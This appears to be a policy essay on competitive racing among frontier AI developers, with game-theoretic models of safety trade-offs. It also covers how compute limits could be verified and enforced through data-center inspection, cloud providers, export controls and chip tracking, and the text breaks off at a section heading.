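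The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the runner-up has 1.2, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.2, and it would prefer the resulting chance of almost 20% that its AI succeeds to losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3. At that level, the runner-up can't win even with no precautions, but the chance of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided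 by e, up to a maximum of 1, so if e were 0.5, the leader could double its safety level to 0.6.

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all choose the same level:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning the race by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added risk matters to the team only if it wins. Winning is less likely with more rivals, so each team becomes more careless as the number of rivals grows.

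The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. In the last row, this is entirely because the top two teams are closer in capability when there are more teams. The gap between them averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. With the same gap, two teams are in as much danger as five. Five teams can be safer than two when teams know only their own capability and precautions slow them only a little. At µ = 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

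With two teams, the danger also rises as they learn more about each other. This is a problem for compute agreements, because each developer could use a registry of chips to see roughly how far ahead its rivals were. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to catch a cheater or respond to one.

### The value of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly labs choose to develop AI when a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. In the model, each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research on stronger models. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but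 going slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. At Gan's κ of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The first term grows with N because each lab considers only 1/N of the danger its own speed adds. The second grows with N because a lead takes business from more rivals.

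| Labs | Reduction in danger needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even when only two labs race, they face nearly nine times the catastrophe risk they would face under a common rule. The rule lowers the risk because a delay that applies to every lab doesn't change who wins.

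These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the danger at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The table also assumes that adding labs doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

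The comparisons within the model are more useful. Halving κ, which sets how much a head start is worth, lowers the three-lab risk from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one of the labs does. Doubling it raises the risk to 81%, the same as adding a fourth lab. So κ matters about as much as whether there are two, three or four labs. Closeness is dangerous only if a lab can still get ahead. Gan also considers labs that publish every finding immediately. They would always be level, yet they would slow down as much as under a common rule, because none could gain a lead.

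*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of firms. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.) In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they devote a larger share to speed when there are more firms. Beyond a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

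Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda find that more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner but can also make it safer. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which includes interviews with them, explains that the safety gain is most likely when there are few firms, since each can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting compute for a small group could therefore increase the danger if firms responded by cutting their safety research first. Exempting compute used for safety would help, provided inspectors could distinguish it from compute used for speed.

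### When one lead decides the outcome

A cartel's members keep to their agreement partly because they expect the others to retaliate if they don't. But retaliation can't hurt a developer that has already won. Suppose that breaking a compute limit gives a developer a probability q of an irreversible lead, after which it has the whole market to itself. Otherwise, the agreement collapses and everyone competes, as in the repeated game of identical firms described earlier. Without the prize, sufficiently patient firms would always keep the limit. With it, even a firm that values the distant future as much as the present keeps the limit only if:

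q ≤ (n − 1) / (n(n + 3))

The table gives this maximum, along with the lower one for a firm that gives the next round a weight of 0.9.

| Firms | Highest q at a weight of 0.9 | Highest q for a perfectly patient firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| 18 | 2.0% | 4.5% |

With two, three or five firms, a chance of little more than one in ten is enough to break the agreement, no matter how patient they are. Reducing the group from 18 to 5 helps somewhat, but reducing it from 5 to 2 makes almost no difference. The calculation leaves out the risk of disaster, which would make firms more cautious, and the fear that a rival will cheat first, which would make them less cautious.

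A smaller prize helps much more. If the winner among five perfectly patient firms could keep only half of the market's profit, the highest tolerable q would rise from 10% to about 23%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) proposes shrinking the prize by having the winner share its gains with the others. It also proposes making developers liable for harm from unsafe systems, though nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

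Tan argues that even a terrible danger wouldn't stop the race by itself. Suppose a rival will deploy its system next month whatever happens, with a 20% chance of global disaster. If a developer can deploy first at the same risk, everyone faces a 20% chance of disaster either way. The size of the disaster then doesn't affect the developer's decision, which depends only on the prize.

The argument is correct if waiting doesn't reduce the danger, but that is a strong assumption. If one developer could lead its rival to wait by delaying, or could use the delay to make its own system safer, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan's model describes a race that has already begun, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. An agreement would be an attempt to change that assumption.

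*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to build AI far more capable than people, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome unless they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. If winning brings a smaller advantage, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower estimate of the harm from a catastrophe. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

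Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk. Players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. But the risk was only to the player who took it, whereas a real AI catastrophe would also harm everyone else.

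People disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Leads over the past few years weren't, since rivals overtook each leader within about a year at most. But those who fear a decisive lead usually have in mind a future system that can speed up its own development, and past leads don't rule that out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that a race to AGI was already under way when it was published, even though several industry leaders had called for one. Developers will decide whether to sign a compute agreement based on how decisive they believe a lead would be, so those beliefs matter more to an agreement than who turns out to be right.

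### When rivals might hold back

Two firms can also restrain each other without a formal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they advance their capability at any moment, up to a top speed of 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

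If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is lower than this, racing is more profitable than pacing, and the firms can't sustain pacing permanently. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. When the risk is higher than that, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does, so a permanent race isn't stable. When the risk is between these two limits, the firms could settle into either pattern.

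With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it waits for a racing rival to catch up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is so small that a modest assurance that the rival would also slow down could change the leader's choice.

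The threat of a future race can make pacing last, but only if firms discover violations soon enough. Suppose the risk while racing is a constant 0.9 and the discount rate is 3 per unit of time. Pacing is then worth 0.40. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival responds immediately and 0.417 if it never responds, so cheating is worthwhile if detection takes long enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms need to know about one another's internal models as well as the ones they sell.

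Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so information only shows the leader how many precautions it has to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, which makes cheating less attractive. Real developers make repeated decisions, so openness probably helps if they have agreed on how to respond when one speeds up. Otherwise, it could just show the laggards how far behind they are.

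Firms may also wait for selfish reasons. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience, but that an advantage from being first can lead them to deploy prematurely. Premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

### The race for records

The developers' behaviour since 2024 looks like a race. Epoch AI has tracked which data center has the most computing power, and its table begins with Colossus 1 taking the record from a Google site.

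| Took the record | Site | Owner of the chips | Days until another site took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 294 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 113 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 70 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 66 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 24 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 66 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | Still led when the observations ended |

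The record doubled about every seven months over this period, but large American sites typically take 18 to 24 months to build. Their owners must therefore have planned most of the computing power that set records in early 2026 well before they knew who would be leading then. At most, each company was responding to what it expected its rivals to build, rather than to each change of leader.

The lead in model quality changed even more often. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead then changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

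Spending has grown along with this competition. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch projects $770 billion for all of 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

The clearest sign that rivalry affects safety decisions is a change Anthropic made in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over them. This closely matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. However, Anthropic had an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that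 also suited its business.

The models differ somewhat on how much Anthropic's old pledge could have achieved. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule would lower it to 6%, so restraint by one lab achieves about a quarter of the benefit. The pledge also applied only if safeguards were missing, so it might never have taken effect.

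### What drove the spending

Some of this growth would have happened without a race, because customers wanted more than developers could supply. *The Epoch Brief* estimates that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. That alone is weak evidence, since developers racing to train larger models would also bid up prices.

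A company with no competitors would probably have bought much of the compute Anthropic added in 2026, because customers were paying enough to cover it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, ending at a rate of about $7.5 billion a quarter. It spent about $3 billion on compute that quarter, and Epoch AI cites reports that this would reach $6 billion in the next.

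Customer demand can't explain all of the growth in compute, because OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research, which earns nothing until a new model goes on sale. But even a monopolist would have had a reason to increase the size of training runs, because larger runs have dependably produced better models. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, including several years with far fewer serious competitors. The record for a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that closer competition accelerated an existing trend rather than creating it.

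The hyperscalers' spending has also grown fairly steadily, at about 70% a year. In February 2026, Epoch predicted their first-quarter total to within 1%. If the companies were mostly reacting to one another's unexpected moves, their spending would probably be harder to predict. A steady trend is still compatible with a race in which each company knows roughly how fast the others' spending is growing.

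### Concentration, numbers and closeness

The concentration of compute does not seem to explain the race. The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute grew in 2024 and 2025, just as the lead began to change hands more often, but most of the developers competing for the best model are not hyperscalers. Among those developers, concentration appears to have fallen. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023, but by the end of 2025 five developers had broadly comparable amounts of compute. The race looked fiercest when there were more strong competitors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if having few of them caused it.

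The number of changes in the lead also exaggerates how much harder developers were trying. If each new record is equally likely to come from any of five developers, four out of five records will bring a new leader on average, compared with half if there are only two developers. Companies also released models more often, which created more opportunities for the lead to change. GPT-4's long lead is only one case, and it might have ended sooner if a rival's project had gone slightly better.

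The AI record can't separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of their closeness, because both increased at the same time, but research on other industries helps. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an economy in which every industry has two leading firms. When the two are level, tougher competition reduces their profits, so each has more to gain from an innovation that puts it ahead. When one is far behind, tougher competition reduces what it could earn by catching up, so it may try less hard. The paper's data on British companies' patents from 1973 to 1994 are consistent with this: innovation rose and then fell as competition increased, and the effect was stronger in industries where firms were technologically close.

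The model always has two firms per industry, so changes in their behaviour come from how close they are. The incentive that leads close rivals to innovate is usually welcome, but it would work against a limit on compute. Anthropic's revised policy also depends on how far ahead the company is, not on how many competitors it has. Closeness therefore seems to cause racing more directly than concentration does, though having more rivals makes it more likely that two of them will be close.

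Mergers between developers would leave fewer parties to an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging them, but two equally strong developers could still race. A flat cap on compute could make matters worse by letting SpaceXAI catch up with OpenAI. If developers could still gain speed by skipping safety tests, the smaller gap would give both a stronger reason to skip them. A proportional cut would avoid this by preserving the gap.

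## Checking and enforcing a limit through data centers, cloud landlords and chip makers

Developers will hold back only if they expect to discover a rival's violation in time to respond. New sites take months or years to build, which gives developers plenty of warning. A forbidden training run at an existing site may take only 100 days and changes nothing outside the building. Having few owners and very large sites therefore helps much more with locating compute than with learning what its users do with it.

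### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI has no power to inspect data centers, so its database is a good measure of what outsiders can learn about them. It looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits often provide further details. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators need an air quality permit for them, and the application may state how many generators there are, how powerful they are and who owns the site. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for cleared land. They recognised the site because its buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

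The researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling, since the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. They count the cooling units and fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of similar products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But the method gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another. It is also hard to apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

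Epoch's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to show who is building the largest sites but much too imprecise for enforcing a quota. If a company declared 300,000 H100e at a site and secretly installed 400,000, the difference would be within that error, and the extra chips would be nearly enough for a frontier training run. Epoch also often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, and a site's capacity doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

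By 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A government could find more, because it can demand records from electricity companies and has its own spy satellites, but it would still struggle to find small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reveal data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 equivalents. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for the building. They cite an image classifier that recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. Electricity records are less conclusive, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

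The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach three training caps that researchers have proposed, if each H100e ran at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

| Cluster (H100e) | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
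| 1,000 | A building with the same coolers as a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually heavy cooling | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | A large site that is difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

Outsiders could police a cap of 10^27 FLOP fairly well, since a violator would need the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips for most of a year. The hardware needed to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fit in a container behind a warehouse. The cap has to fall as algorithms improve, so satellites become less useful for spotting violations over time. Better chips have the same effect because they fit more compute into each megawatt.

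These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A violator might also be able to link several small sites that wouldn't attract attention individually.

### Looking inside

Inspectors can determine how many chips a data center holds by counting them on site. Governments could in principle begin such inspections almost at once, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The inspectors would also look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the study, published in March 2026, compares this to inspections under the START nuclear weapons treaty.

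Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called *compute accounting*. The operator logs the work its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the operator has to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run. The largest sites are the easiest to find, but the larger the site, the larger the share of its chips' time that must be accounted for. In 100 days, the 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2 could do about 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP at half speed. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use only 16% of that, so inspectors would have to account for at least 84% of the chips' time. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.8%.

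Limiting how fast chips can exchange data would be simpler. Chips that train a model together constantly send each other corrections to its weights, while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Working alone, a group of 128 H100s would take six months to reach 10^24 FLOP and five years to reach 10^25. Inspectors would have to check the cables and network equipment but wouldn't need to see any code. This could work well for an agreement with a fairly high cap, but not a very low one.

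#### Protecting secrets

To check a log thoroughly, inspectors need to rerun some of the work it records, which could expose a developer's code and models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to avoid this. While the chips run, trusted hardware computes a short string from their code and data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the string, but different data would give a different string. The developer later encrypts the data and sends it to a neutral data center that the parties built and guard together. Software there checks that the data matches the string, tests whether the work broke the rules, and releases only the result.

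Some of Nvidia's chips already have the *confidential computing* features that one version of this scheme needs. These features let two parties run a program on each other's private data while learning only the result. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the features would withstand every attack by a state. The other version needs new devices in the network that engineers have yet to develop.

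*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends combining six largely independent checks. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement. The table combines its assessment with those of the other two studies.

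| Measure | How soon it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Almost at once | Governments must admit foreigners to sensitive buildings |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation | Insiders may be few and loyal |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips or networks | Several months to two years for some designs | Many designs still have unsolved technical problems |
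| New security features inside chips | Several years | It is hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions |

The studies seem to disagree about how soon states could verify a limit. Harack and colleagues think that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, or perhaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart think that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. The difference is mostly about how much access inspectors would have. Scher and Thiergart let inspectors make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that would still work if the agreement covered secret military and intelligence uses of AI.

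Harack and colleagues also make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that algorithms improve quickly and that training across many sites loses little efficiency. Under these assumptions, inspectors have to cover small sites as well, so it helps much less that there are few large ones. Their timeline is optimistic in another way, since it depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it.

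Experts disagree even more about hardware that rival states could trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. An agreement that had to start soon would therefore depend on inspectors and informants, and on governments letting them work.

### Cloud landlords

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a few cloud companies could report a developer that broke a limit or refuse to rent it chips. In one system the UN board describes, a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company checks that it has before providing the chips. The cloud company knows who the customer is, how many chips it has rented and for how long. It can also tell, without reading any of the customer's code, that 100,000 linked chips have been busy for three months.

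But no single landlord knows about all of a large developer's compute. OpenAI rents from at least five, so a government would have to combine reports from all of them. The UN board also warns that developers may rent in countries outside the system.

#### The American rule of November 2026

The United States adopted a control of this kind in November 2026, though it aimed to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy, rather than to enforce an agreement. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to companies based in China or other countries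 under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia is about 120 times the threshold, and Tencent's in Japan is about 50 times.

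The threshold is low enough that a single site below it could not practically complete a frontier training run. 750 H100 equivalents running at half their peak speed would take more than 40 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but they could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in four or five months. A company could rent just under the threshold at many sites, though it would need about 155 of them for a 100-day frontier run. It would also have to hide the links between them, because the rule treats linked data centers that share work as one.

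Cloud landlords have a strong reason to cooperate because they need more chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip sellers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. A licence can also become necessary after delivery if the data center starts serving restricted customers. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

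The rule has several weaknesses. It depends on what sellers know, so a Chinese company could use a foreign front company to hide its identity. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, so a company like ByteDance might claim to be using chips to recommend videos while using them to train a language model. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that officials will review applications case by case, so they may approve some large clusters.

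The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also asked Congress for a law granting it this power. The government seems to have been divided. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

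Enforcement abroad needs other governments' help. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia does this, inspectors would know much more about clusters in a country that hosts many of them.

#### Landlords with a stake in their tenants

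Cloud landlords have conflicts of interest as enforcers. Amazon and Google both rent computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, so either could lose rent and share value by reporting a violation. But Google also competes with Anthropic, as does SpaceX, another of its landlords. These competitors could use inspections to learn about Anthropic's plans, or cut off its access to chips over a minor breach. A landlord might therefore be too lenient or too strict, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was behind its decision.

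Banks have a similar conflict when they check customers for money laundering, a precedent the UN board mentions. They earn money from the customers they are supposed to report, so governments punish banks that fail to report them. Penalties would work for cloud companies too, but they wouldn't stop a landlord from treating a competitor unfairly. It would be safer for landlords to pass their records to an independent inspectorate, which would decide whether a tenant had broken the limit. The landlord would disconnect the tenant's chips only if the inspectorate ordered it to.

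Developers that train on their own companies' chips have no landlord to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used about 52% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, most of it on chips their own companies owned. Google's cloud division would be unlikely to report DeepMind voluntarily. A system that relied on landlords would burden OpenAI and Anthropic much more than these three competitors, so it would also need direct inspections of those three.

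### Chip makers and their suppliers

Governments can also control chips before they reach a data center. At several steps in the supply chain, only a few companies can do the work. American rules apply to many of these companies abroad because the rules cover foreign products made with American technology.

| Step | Companies | Possible control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Refuse to sell or service machines | Machines that factories already have |
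| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Refuse sales to unapproved chip makers | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Most advanced chip production | TSMC makes almost all | Refuse orders from unapproved designers, record every chip | Factories in China |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others | Refuse buyers, build in location checks | Resale and chips already sold |

Controls take longer to work at earlier steps in the supply chain. If Nvidia stops deliveries, a developer runs short of new chips within months, but if ASML stops selling machines, factories can keep making chips with the machines they already have.

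The United States already restricts all four steps to some extent. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes how the December 2024 controls extended to high-bandwidth memory. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies. These companies must presume that a designer's advanced chips are AI chips for data centers, and so need a licence, unless the designer has approved or authorised status.

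The November 2026 rule left designers fewer ways to show otherwise. Those based in Israel, for instance, can no longer qualify as "authorised", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

These controls have slowed China without stopping it. By the end of 2026, Chinese companies may get a quarter of their AI compute from chips rented abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Only a few suppliers had to obey the controls, but officials still had to decide whom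 to cut off, and the Commerce Department faced criticism for not placing Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, on its trade blacklist.

#### Tracking where chips go

Nvidia and other designers could also build chips whose location can be checked remotely. Servers in several places would send requests to a chip and measure how long its signed replies take to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Several servers together can narrow the location down to a region, but not to a building. Scher and Thiergart consider the main weakness to be the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. A state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

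Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could of course track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

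The bill would allow site inspections or sworn company statements instead of signals. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found signals the cheapest of the three.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't make it possible to switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would make each advanced chip check its licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences would then have great power over everyone else's AI systems. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through such a mechanism. China would probably insist on something similar, since an American agency could otherwise shut down its chips during an unrelated dispute.

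In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, and the Match Act would require American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

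With so few suppliers, each also has a lot to lose and plenty of money for lobbying. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. In 2025, Nvidia led a White House-backed campaign that removed another chip bill from the defence package. It sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the Chinese region in the three months to October 2026, though it had stopped selling the more powerful H200s there. A limit on compute for everyone would threaten far more of Nvidia's sales than restrictions on China do, and would probably meet stronger opposition.

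Such a limit would also need new laws. Export controls restrict where chips go and which foreign companies may use them, but they do not stop an American company from training a larger model on its own chips in Texas.

### The chips already sold

Suppliers can register every new chip, but not those that left the factory years ago. The parties would have to find the older chips when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this would be a one-time task if every new chip then went into a monitored site.

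Much of the task is easier because honest declarations from just five hyperscalers would account for most of the world's AI compute. Inspectors could check these declarations against sales records. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100e could fill more than 230 clusters of 4,300. In three years, if algorithms keep improving, a cluster of that size could train a model that matches today's frontier models. Most of the missing chips probably have ordinary owners whom nobody has identified, but the parties to an agreement couldn't be sure.

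Chips sold before registration began would become a smaller share of the world's compute as factories made more. If the total continues to double about every nine months, the old chips would make up half of it after nine months, a quarter after 18 months and 6% after three years. Any secret cluster of old chips would then be small compared with the registered ones, though still large enough to train a model as strong as today's. If the parties stopped chip production instead, the old chips would remain a much larger share of the total. The halt would be simple to verify because so few factories can make advanced chips, but it would make any hidden chips more valuable to whoever held them.

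## What the leading firms agreed to in 2026, and the antitrust obstacle

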